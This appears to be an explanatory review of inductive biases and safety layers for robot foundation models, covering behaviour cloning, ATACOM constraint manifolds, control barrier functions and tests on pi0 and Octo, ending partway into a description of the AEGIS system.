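# Inductive biases for safer robot foundation models

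## Robot foundation models and inductive biases

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motion. Developers train it on data from many tasks, and often from many robots, so that one network can follow instructions for new tasks or adapt to them with a little further training. Roboticists call such a network a policy, meaning a function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take the instruction as a sentence, such as "put the apple in the box".

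Robot foundation models are trained mostly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their commands. The resulting policies are not guaranteed to behave safely, especially in situations unlike their training data. Researchers have responded by adding structure, inside the network or around it, that favours some motions and rules out others. In machine learning, assumptions of this sort are called inductive biases.

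### From images to motion

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative current VLA with about five billion parameters. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, still listed π0.7 as its newest named model in October 2026, when the company opened a test service that lets customers fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots.

The model receives up to four camera views (front, one per wrist, sometimes rear), each with a few seconds of history. It also receives the robot's joint positions and a prompt that names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"). The prompt can include labels for the desired speed and quality, or pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. All of this goes into the backbone, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on images and text before it was adapted to robots. A smaller network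 of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activations to produce the motion. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) find the same layout across modern VLAs: an image encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder.

The action expert outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts in one pass. In π0.7, a chunk has 50 steps. Most of the robots in the study take 50 commands per second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes 15 or 25 of these steps before the model computes the next chunk. The arm therefore follows a plan based on older images for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and if a hand enters the workspace during that time, the queued commands do not change.

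Each action specifies where the joints or the gripper should go. A simple low-level controller then drives the motors towards that target, even if it is two centimetres below the tabletop. Safety mechanisms usually intervene just before the controller acts. The policy's command before any such mechanism changes it is called the nominal action.

### Behaviour cloning and flow matching

Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. For $N$ demonstrations, the objective that Li and colleagues give amounts to minimising

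$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a^i_t \,\big|\, o^i_{1:t},\, \ell^i\big).$$

Here $\ell^i$ is the instruction that goes with demonstration $i$, $o^i_{1:t}$ is everything observed in it up to step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to $a^i_t$, the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make those actions likely. The formula averages only over demonstrated situations and has no term for collisions, so it can penalise a one-centimetre deviation as much in free air as beside a wine glass.

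Demonstrators often solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them steer around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average of their actions steers into the bottle. The policy should therefore represent a distribution over action chunks and draw one sample from it, and flow matching is a common way to do this. *π0.7* uses it, and *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) gives the standard recipe. Training takes a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{a}_1$, a chunk of pure random noise $\mathbf{a}_0$ and a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and forms the blend

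$$\mathbf{a}_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{a}_0 + \tau\,\mathbf{a}_1 .$$

The network learns to use the blend and the observation to predict $\mathbf{a}_1 - \mathbf{a}_0$, the direction from noise to demonstration. At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it produces a usable action chunk. The policy in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) takes ten steps and π0.7 takes five. Each step requires another pass through the action expert, which adds delay (*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). Engineers can also intervene during these steps, before the motion is final.

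Training data for robot foundation models is no longer limited to clean demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also train on failed episodes and recordings of earlier models at work, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, they ask the model for top quality and no mistakes. Their examples of a mistake are a missed grasp and the wrong subtask, so the mistake label is not close to a safety label. They report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and range from 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. These rates count finished tasks, so they can include runs in which the robot knocked something over.

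### Why safe demonstrations do not make a safe policy

An imitator's actions determine what it observes next. One slightly wrong movement puts the arm where no demonstrator's arm ever was, and there the network has no example to follow, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on situations the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If $J$ is the total expected cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, then

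$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon ,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which a first error can happen, the other from the number of later steps it can spoil. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors would add an expected cost of 0.1, while the bound permits 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do reach quadratic growth.

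Their remedy, DAgger, runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training set and trains again. The performance gap between the policy and the expert then grows only linearly with $T$, provided the expert could recover quickly from the policy's errors. However, collecting this data requires letting an imperfect policy drive the machine into bad states.

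These bounds treat each action as right or wrong, which suits discrete actions, such as moves in a game, better than continuous ones, such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that errors can grow faster when actions are continuous. On some problems, the imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with task length. This happens even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and a dataset too small to tell them apart. Sending no commands would be stable in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, while a policy that imitates well enough destabilises one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending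 no commands ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

This result applies to present-day VLAs less than it might seem, because the theorem covers only smooth policies that choose one action at a time, either deterministically or with noise that does not depend on the state. Policies that generate actions from noise or commit to whole chunks fall outside it. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy (a close relative of flow matching) did better than plain cloning, and chunking improved it further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and broader data collection as remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the physical system is unstable, no method limited to recorded demonstrations avoids exponential error in the worst case.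 All these results concern the expected gap between imitator and expert on the demonstrated task, so they do not cover a new object on the table or a person leaning over it.

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue for built-in constraints rather than relying on enough safe demonstrations to produce safe behaviour. Supervised learning offers no formal guarantee of safety, because more data brings the policy closer to the demonstrators' behaviour but never rules out a dangerous action. It is also an inefficient way to learn rules that engineers already know and can specify in a few lines of geometry, such as joint limits and the position of a table. A policy may need an unreasonable number of extra demonstrations to approximate these rules, especially if it must handle unfamiliar objects or an animal wandering into the workspace,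 and some of that data could not be collected responsibly.

Their experiments support the basic worry. Two robot foundation models, π0 and Octo, still hit the table or broke their limits after being fine-tuned on safe demonstrations. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that Octo's violations grew with longer training. The argument about guarantees holds for any policy trained by cloning alone, but it does not show how often such a policy fails in practice. The argument about data is plausible but less secure, because these experiments compare different amounts of training, not different numbers of demonstrations, and so do not establish how many demonstrations would be enough. Both arguments also assume that someone can write the constraint down.

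### What an inductive bias is

An inductive bias is any assumption, built in or trained in, that makes a learner favour some behaviours over others that fit the data equally well. Tölle and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean restricting a policy so that it generates only safe trajectories.

Suppose a robot gripper is trained on demonstrations in which it descends onto objects at least 5 cm tall, moving at $h$ cm/s when it is $h$ cm above the table. Policy A descends at $h$ cm/s at every height. Policy B does the same, but never moves slower than 5 cm/s. The two policies behave identically on the demonstrations, and more data from objects this tall cannot distinguish them. They differ when the robot has to pick up a strawberry less than 5 cm tall from the table. Policy A slows down as it nears the surface, while policy B hits the table at 5 cm/s if it overshoots the fruit.

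Whether training produces A or B depends on the learner's inductive bias. A learner limited to proportional rules will find A, while a learner biased toward rules with a minimum speed will find B. Every learner has some such bias, which may be a bad one, because the data alone never determine what to do in a new place.

A designer who knows where the table is need not leave this to chance. A hard constraint holds for every output of the policy, whatever its weights, as long as the stated assumptions are true. Here it could be a line of code after the network that caps the descent speed at $h$. Policy B then behaves like policy A below 5 cm. A soft constraint is a preference expressed through data, penalties or regularisation, such as extra demonstrations with strawberries or a training penalty for fast descents near the table. It will probably slow the gripper down, but the trained policy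 may still violate it. A hard constraint can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. For example, if the camera system places the table 2 cm too low, the cap still allows 2 cm/s when the gripper touches the table.

A hard constraint should keep the system in the safe set, which contains all states of robot and scene that satisfy every stated constraint. In this example, the safe set is all heights above zero. A safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. With the speed cap, the height after $t$ seconds is at least $h(0)\,e^{-t}$, which never reaches zero, so the safe set is forward invariant. This assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A heavy arm 1 cm above the table and moving down at 50 cm/s still satisfies the height constraint, but its motors cannot stop it in time. Constraints for real machines must therefore limit speed early enough to leave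 room for braking.

A predictable policy is not necessarily safe. Policy B is perfectly predictable and dangerous near the table. A policy that responds to a rotated scene with a correspondingly rotated motion will also rotate its collisions, and a motion that always converges to its target will do so even when the target is somebody's hand. Predictability makes failures easier to find in testing and to guard against, but it doesn't prevent them. Geometry also doesn't capture every hazard, since a gripper that never touches the table can still pour water over a laptop.

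Designers can introduce an inductive bias at several points between the training data and the motors. A safety layer at the action output maps each action the policy proposes to one that satisfies the constraints. A correction during action generation can steer the action chunk as it is denoised, which may keep the result closer to motions the policy learned. Symmetry built into the network architecture can force the policy to treat rotated or mirrored scenes alike. Designers can also constrain the form of the motion by limiting the policy to trajectories that are smooth or that converge to a goal. The training objective can reward safe behaviour or penalise violations, which yields a soft constraint.

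## Restricting actions to a constraint manifold

A cap on descent speed handles one constraint and one direction of motion. A real arm has about seven joints, each with its own limits, and turning one joint can move the elbow, wrist and gripper at once, so a separate cap for each hazard is not enough. Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold (ATACOM) is a safety layer that handles all the constraints together, using a few matrix operations per control cycle. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) give its theory in detail in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*.

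ATACOM was developed for reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error and may attempt almost any action. ATACOM must keep the robot safe whatever action it receives. It is therefore just as suitable for a policy trained by imitation, and in March 2025 Tölle and colleagues proposed it as a safety layer for any generalist robot policy.

### From inequalities to a surface

Let $s$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings. We write the safety requirements as $K$ inequalities, $k(s) \leq 0$. For example, if a gripper at height $z$ must stay above a table at height $z_{\text{table}}$, then $k(s) = z_{\text{table}} - z$.

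An inequality puts no condition on the robot's velocity until the robot reaches the boundary, and by then it is late to react. ATACOM turns each inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable $\mu_i \geq 0$:

$$c(s,\mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0 .$$

The slack is the remaining margin, so a gripper 5 cm above the table has a slack of 5 cm. All pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Every safe state corresponds to exactly one point on this surface, because the state determines the slack. Unsafe states have no point on it, because their slack would have to be negative.

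At each point, the tangent space of the surface contains the velocities that keep state and slack on it. For the gripper, these are the velocities at which every centimetre of descent uses up a centimetre of slack. To keep the slack from running out, Liu and colleagues make it change according to

$$\dot\mu_i = \alpha(\mu_i)\,u_{\mu,i} .$$

Here $u_{\mu,i}$ is a virtual command that the layer computes alongside the real one, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function of the slack with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A given virtual command therefore has less effect on the slack when the slack is smaller. Liu and colleagues show that if the virtual command is bounded and $\alpha$ is not infinitely steep, the slack shrinks no faster than exponentially, so it cannot reach zero in finite time.

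### The control law

The derivation assumes control-affine dynamics, which means that the command enters the equation of motion linearly:

$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u_s .$$

The term $f(s)$ is the drift, the motion that occurs with no command. For an arm that accepts joint velocities and follows them accurately, the drift is zero and $G$ is the identity matrix.

State and slack stay on the manifold if $c$ does not change over time. Differentiating $c$ and inserting the two equations of motion gives

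$$\psi(s) + J_u \begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = 0, \qquad J_u = \begin{bmatrix} J_k G & A(\mu) \end{bmatrix} .$$

The matrix $J_k$ contains the gradients of the constraints, $A(\mu)$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $\alpha(\mu_i)$, and $\psi = J_k f$ is the rate at which drift alone changes the constraints. If the robot takes $U$ real commands, this is a system of $K$ equations with $U + K$ unknowns, which leaves $U$ degrees of freedom, as many as the policy has. For example, an arm controlled by seven joint velocities still has a seven-dimensional action space after the layer imposes its constraints.

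The layer computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u ,$$

where $u$ is the nominal action and $J_u^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J_u$, which gives the smallest command that produces a required change. The first term compensates for drift. The second corrects errors: it is zero while the robot is safe, and after a violation it pushes the robot back at a rate set by the gain $\lambda$. The columns of $B_u$ form a basis of the tangent space, so the third term translates the policy's action into motion along the manifold. The robot executes $u_s$, and in the next cycle the layer reads the slack afresh from the new state.

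Many different bases span the same tangent space, and a poorly chosen one could turn a command to move left into a command to move up. Standard numerical methods can also produce bases that change abruptly between neighbouring states. Liu and colleagues rotate the basis so that it varies smoothly and matches the robot's original command axes as closely as possible. A reinforcement learner could adapt to an unusual basis during training, but a robot foundation model that never trained with the layer could not, so its commands need to keep their meaning.

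### A point moving toward a wall

Consider a point at position $x$ that moves along a line toward a wall at zero. The constraint is $k(x) = x \leq 0$, the slack is $\mu = -x$, and the point moves at whatever speed $u$ the policy commands. Then $J_u = [\,1 \;\; \alpha(\mu)\,]$, and the unit vector perpendicular to it is $(\alpha, -1)/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. Liu and colleagues print this vector with the opposite sign in their version of the example, but aligning it with the original command gives the sign used here. The first component is what reaches the motors:

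$$\dot x = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u .$$

In the simplest case, the slack changes at a rate proportional to itself, $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$. A command of 1 m/s toward the wall then moves the point at $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$, which is 0.45 m/s at a margin of 0.5 m and 0.10 m/s at 0.1 m. As with the speed cap on the gripper, the point gets closer to the wall but never reaches it.

This choice slows the robot a long way from the wall. The exponential form $\alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$ concentrates the braking near the boundary, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates it more. Tölle and colleagues use $\beta = 2$ in one of their experiments and $\beta = 10$ in the other. For the point and the wall, the fraction of the commanded speed that remains is:

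| Margin | $\alpha = \mu$ | $\alpha = e^{2\mu}-1$ | $\alpha = e^{10\mu}-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 m | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 m | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Late braking requires a fast controller. Close to the wall, the setting $\beta = 10$ turns a command of 1 m/s into a speed of about ten times the remaining gap per second. If the layer updates 60 times a second, the point covers a sixth of the gap between updates. At five updates a second, it would travel twice the gap before the next update. Early braking can reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues trained a simulated planar robot to drive around a round obstacle, it did not hit the obstacle at any setting, but at the most cautious one ($\alpha = 0.3\mu$) it failed to reach its target in time.

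If the wall moves toward the point at speed $v$, the drift term makes the point back away at $v/(1+\alpha^2)$, even if the policy commands nothing. With $\alpha = \mu$, that is 0.8$v$ at half a metre and 0.99$v$ at 10 cm. When the wall recedes, the same formula would make the point follow it, so Liu and colleagues compensate only for drift toward a boundary.

### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that the constraint manifold is forward invariant under this control law. They measure the violation by $V = \tfrac12 c^{\mathsf T} c$, which is zero on the manifold, and show that

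$$\dot V = -\lambda\, c^{\mathsf T} J_u J_u^{\dagger}\, c \;\leq\; 0 .$$

A robot that starts on the manifold stays there, and one that starts slightly outside returns to it. The proof does not depend on the policy's action $u$, because $J_u B_u = 0$. It therefore holds whether the policy is good, bad or random, and in scenes absent from the training data. It also covers policies that switch abruptly from one sampled action to the next, provided each action lasts for some minimum time.

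The robot can fail to return to the manifold from deep inside a forbidden region. At the centre of a round obstacle, for instance, every way out is equally long and the correction term is zero. The proof excludes such points by requiring the robot to start close enough to the safe set.

No model is exact, so a second theorem adds a disturbance smaller than $\omega$ to the dynamics. The constraint violation then settles below roughly $\eta_J\,\omega/\lambda$, where $\eta_J$ is an upper bound on the size of the constraint gradients. Suppose the constraint on the point near the wall has a gradient of size 1, the disturbance is at most 5 cm/s and $\lambda = 10$ per second. The point can then end up at most 5 mm past the boundary, so an engineer can draw the boundary 5 mm in front of the real wall.

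Both theorems assume that the constraints are known functions with continuous gradients and that the dynamics are known and control-affine. They also assume that the layer has access to the state, including the positions and velocities of anything that moves. Liu and colleagues tested how much the velocities matter by running a simple goal-seeking controller among ten obstacles on fixed paths, with 1,000 simulated episodes per setting. An episode succeeded if the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

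| Top obstacle speed relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with exact velocities, the layer cannot save a robot from an obstacle that moves faster than it does.

The method also depends on a safe command existing. The equation for $u_s$ may have no solution if more constraints are at their boundary than there are commands, or if the gradients of those constraints are not independent. Motor limits can rule out a solution even when neither problem occurs. Liu and colleagues consider designing constraints that respect these limits an open problem. If no command satisfies every constraint, the layer still returns the least-squares compromise, which may be unsafe. The layer also accounts for only one step ahead, so a robot that follows its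 commands exactly can still drive into a gap between moving obstacles and get trapped.

The heavy arm that cannot stop in time also breaks the conditions. If the command is an acceleration, it has no immediate effect on position, so a constraint on position alone gives the layer no way to restrict the command. Liu and colleagues replace the position constraint $k(s) \leq 0$ with $\zeta(k(s)) + \dot k(s) \leq 0$, where $\zeta$ is an increasing function with $\zeta(0) = 0$. This lowers the allowed speed of approach as the arm nears the boundary, which forces it to start braking early.

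### Tests on reinforcement learning robots

In a simulated air hockey task, a KUKA arm with seven joints learned by reinforcement learning to hit a puck into a goal. With an accurate model of its maximum speed, the arm violated a constraint in 0.1% of episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 updates a second and to errors in following the commanded velocities. Violations were more common when the model overstated the arm's maximum speed, because the layer then relied on evasive motions that the motors could not produce. A model that understated the speed generally led to fewer violations and slower play.

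A real arm then practised for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluation runs stayed close to zero.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried ATACOM on a TIAGo++, a mobile robot with arms. The robot reached for objects on a shelf in 25 trials, and in another 25 it carried a cup past a person who had been told to look at a phone and ignore the robot. It had no collisions in any of the trials. It located the shelf objects and the person by motion capture, which uses external cameras that few homes or warehouses have. The researchers state that safety requires "perfect perception" and a tracking controller that follows commands closely.

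### π0 on a pick-and-place task

At a workshop of the ICRA robotics conference in May 2025, Tölle and colleagues reported tests of ATACOM on two robot foundation models. Their ATACOM layer uses the control law above, with the policy's output as the nominal action.

The first experiment used π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a Franka Research 3 arm. Operators controlled the arm remotely to record about 300 demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them in a box. The demonstrations were safe, but the operators recorded them without the safety layer, and the researchers did no fine-tuning for safety. π0 was trained for 10,000 steps and produced joint velocities at 15 Hz. The safety layer ran at 60 Hz, so it could recompute the safe version of each action about four times as the arm moved.

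The layer enforced three types of constraint. For the first two, the researchers covered critical parts of the arm with virtual spheres. Each sphere had to stay inside the workspace and outside the boxes they drew around obstacles using camera images. The third type kept each joint within its range through a single smooth inequality, $(q-\bar q)^2/\Delta q^2 - 1 \leq 0$, where $\bar q$ is the middle of the range and $\Delta q$ is half its width.

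As printed, the formula for the obstacle boxes returns a distance of zero for every point inside a box, however deep. Once a sphere has entered a box, the error-correction term therefore has no depth or direction to use in pushing it back out. For these constraints, the protection comes almost entirely from slowing the arm before contact.

The three tasks differed in their hazards. In the easy one, the arm picked up a plastic fruit and could hit the table, especially when reaching for something as small as a strawberry. In the medium one, it picked up a tennis ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box. The hard task had up to three obstacles. Tölle and colleagues give the average time of successful runs:

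| Task | π0 alone | π0 with the layer | Success with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 26 s | 24 s | higher |
| Medium | 23 s | 30 s | slightly lower |
| Hard | 22 s | 22 s | lower, the clearest drop |

They report that every run with the layer was safe. Without it, π0 often hit the table in the easy task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two, even in runs that ended with the object in the box.

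According to the researchers, the restriction improved performance in the easy task because π0 on its own tended to press the gripper into the table. That contact pushed the gripper out of position and spoiled the grasp, while the layer held it just above the surface, where it lined up better with the fruit. This probably also explains the time saved. The benefit depends on the constraint keeping the gripper where the task needs it. When the ball lay next to a cardboard box, the layer slowed the arm exactly where it had to work, which would explain the extra seven seconds.

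The equal times in the hard task are more difficult to interpret because the averages include only successful runs. Fewer runs succeeded with the layer, so the slowest or most obstructed attempts may be missing from its average.

The study shows success and safety rates only as bars in a chart, and its text gives neither percentages nor the number of times the robot attempted each task. These omissions matter most for the claim that every run was safe, because even 20 runs without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of almost 14%. The rates are also conditional. One is the share of safe runs that succeeded, and another is the share of successful runs that were safe. A user would rather know the safe success rate, which is the share of all runs that completed the task without a collision. It equals the task success rate multiplied by the share of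 successes that were safe, but the text gives neither number.

### Octo on the air hockey table

In the second experiment, Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned Octo, an open-source generalist policy, to hit a puck into a goal with a KUKA arm. They used 500 simulated trajectories from a conventional motion planner that respected the constraints without using ATACOM. Octo output a velocity for the mallet across the table 12.5 times a second. A standard calculation converted this into joint velocities, which the ATACOM layer corrected 50 times a second.

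Of the 14 constraints, two kept the mallet in a narrow band of heights at the table surface, three kept it away from the table's edges, two kept the wrist and elbow from dropping too low, and seven enforced the joint limits. The theorem's conditions can still hold with 14 constraints on seven joints, because they restrict only the constraints that are at their boundary at the same moment.

Tölle and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each of several checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, and recorded the success rate and the largest violation. Octo stayed within the limits at every checkpoint with the layer, but violated them heavily throughout without it. Both success rates were similar and rose with training. The researchers conclude that the layer is not overly conservative, which is a fair reading for this task because a good shot rarely requires the arm to stay near a limit.

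This is better evidence than the π0 experiment. With no violations in five hundred episodes, the true violation rate would be at most about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, for episodes like those in the simulator. However, the layer had the exact state of a simulated robot, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in perception. The researchers also ran Octo with the layer on a real table, where they tracked the puck by motion capture and fed the policy images from a simulator that mirrored the real scene. They describe the performance as reasonable but give no figures. They made no comparison on the real table because they judged Octo too dangerous to run without the layer.

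Neither experiment systematically tested the layer outside the training distribution. The π0 evaluation varied the positions of the fruit and the box, as well as the surrounding clutter, but these had also varied in the demonstrations. The case for safety in unfamiliar scenes therefore depends on the proof, which doesn't involve training data, and on whether its assumptions hold in those scenes.

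Tölle and colleagues concede that the approach's main limitation is its need for known constraints, since nobody can specify every constraint in advance for a robot in an open-ended environment. The layer doesn't account for an obstacle that nobody has turned into a constraint, so the robot can hit it even though the theorem still holds. Their set-up also needs several depth cameras to place boxes around obstacles. They suggest that a single moving camera might be enough, or that a language model could propose constraints before the robot starts work, but they tested neither idea.

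### Slowing a robot that is backing away

In the wall example, the layer also slows the robot's retreat, because it multiplies the command by the same factor in both directions. With $\alpha = \mu$, a point 10 cm from the wall that tries to retreat at 1 m/s moves at only 0.10 m/s. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a flaw in the original method. A robot close to a boundary has trouble leaving it, and with many constraints the robot becomes overly cautious.

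Their variant, ATACOM-DC, first compensates for drift and then checks the sign of each constraint's rate of change under the proposed action. If the action would move the robot away from a boundary, the layer ignores that constraint when it computes the tangent basis. The robot can then retreat from a boundary almost exactly as commanded, but it meets the same resistance as before when it approaches one. Magliano and colleagues argue that the guarantee survives because the change affects only actions that were already safe. Their argument assumes a perfect model, perfect constraints, and a basis that never reverses the direction of a command. In simulated reinforcement learning tasks, robots learned significantly faster with ATACOM-DC and sometimes performed better at the end of training. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original method, so this is not an independent test.

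The flaw may matter more for robot foundation models than for the robots in those simulations. A reinforcement learner that trains with the layer can learn to issue larger commands when moving away from a table. A policy trained on demonstrations without the layer has had no chance to learn this, so after grasping a strawberry it commands the same lift its demonstrators used. In the one-dimensional example with $\beta = 10$, rising from 1 cm to 10 cm above the table at a constant commanded speed takes about 2.4 times as long as it would without the layer. The cameras then show the arm lower than in any demonstration at that stage of the lift, so the next action chunk starts from a less familiar situation.

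A layer can avoid this by changing an action only when it would break a constraint. *VLSA* (2025) describes such a layer for vision-language-action models, which uses control barrier functions and works by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites other recent filters for these models that also use control barrier functions.

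## Correcting actions with control barrier functions

A safety layer can use a control barrier function (CBF) to test each action before the robot executes it. The layer sends actions that pass to the motors unchanged and replaces any that fail with the closest action that passes.

### The barrier condition

A CBF is a smooth function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a point near a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ does not decrease at any point of the boundary. Nagumo's theorem puts no condition on the interior, so a robot may approach the boundary at full speed as long as it stops there. Some later methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere,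 which is too strict because a gripper could then never move closer to a table.

The current definition allows $h$ to decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha(h) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The function $h$ is a CBF if, in every state, some available command satisfies this inequality. In the simplest case, $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a constant gain $\gamma$. The inequality then implies

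$$h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

so a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside, $h$ is negative and $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, which forces $h$ to rise until the robot is back at the boundary. The proof by Ames and colleagues requires that the gradient of $h$ is not zero on the boundary and that the controller's output varies continuously with the state, without becoming infinitely steep. They also give a converse for bounded safe sets: if any controller at all can keep the robot inside, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some $\alpha$.

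### The smallest change to an action

Suppose again that the command $u$ enters the equation of motion linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$. By the chain rule, $\dot h$ is then linear in $u$ as well, and the safety layer can find the closest safe action by solving

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \geq -\alpha(h(x)),$$

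where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action. This is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle in about a millisecond at this size. Each further obstacle adds one more linear constraint.

With a single constraint and no limits on the command, the solution has a closed form. Let $a = G^{\mathsf T}\nabla h$ be the direction in which a change of command raises $\dot h$ fastest. Then

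$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max\!\big(0,\; -\alpha(h) - \nabla h^{\mathsf T} f - a^{\mathsf T}u_{\text{nom}}\big).$$

The maximum is zero if the nominal action already satisfies the condition. Otherwise it measures the shortfall, and the correction changes the action only along $a$. For example, a gripper descending diagonally toward a table keeps its sideways speed and loses part of its downward speed.

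For a point that moves toward a wall at the commanded speed $u$, let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the wall, so that $\dot d = -u$. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the condition becomes $u \leq 10d$. At 2 cm from the wall, the layer cuts a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s. Above 5 cm, the same command passes unchanged, and a command to retreat always passes.

Unlike the CBF layer, the original ATACOM also slows safe commands near the wall. At a margin of 1 cm and with $\beta = 10$, it reduces a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.05 m/s whether the robot is moving toward the wall or away from it. The CBF layer caps the approach at 0.1 m/s and leaves the retreat speed unchanged. However, ATACOM always returns a command, while a QP can have no solution. Both methods need a known, differentiable constraint and a model of how commands move the robot, and neither guarantee depends on the training data.

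### Holding a command between updates

The exponential bound assumes that the layer recomputes the command continuously. A real controller computes a command, holds it for a time step $T$ and then computes the next one. In the wall example, the point covers $10\,d\,T$ during one step, so

$$d_{k+1} = (1 - 10T)\,d_k .$$

At 20 updates a second, the distance halves at each step, from 2 cm to 1 cm to 5 mm, and never reaches zero. At 5 updates a second, each step multiplies the distance by $-1$, so the point hits the wall even though the command of 0.2 m/s satisfied the CBF condition when the layer computed it. The same would happen with ATACOM at $\beta = 10$.

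Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that cover the time between updates. One of them, written for the wall, is

$$\dot d \;\geq\; -\frac{\gamma_0}{T}\,d \;+\; \tfrac12\,T\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma_0 \leq 1 .$$

The number $\eta$ bounds how fast the approach can accelerate while the command stays the same. For motion in a straight line at constant speed, $\eta$ is zero, and the condition limits the gain to $1/T$. A gain of 10 therefore requires at least 10 updates a second. A gripper swinging on an arc can speed up toward the wall without a new command, so $\eta$ is positive. If the approach speed can increase by 1 m/s every second, then at 20 updates a second and a gain of 10, the extra term is 0.025 m/s, and the point has to stop approaching 2.5 mm short of the wall.

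*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids the derivative. It predicts the value of $h$ at the end of the interval if the command is held, compares it with the value at the start, and adds a small margin for the time in between.

These results concern the rate of the safety layer, which can run much more often than the VLA, as it did in the π0 experiment.

### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO benchmark

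In December 2025, *VLSA* introduced AEGIS, a system that applies the quadratic program to vision-language-action models without retraining them. A vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the object's measured points. It represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm.

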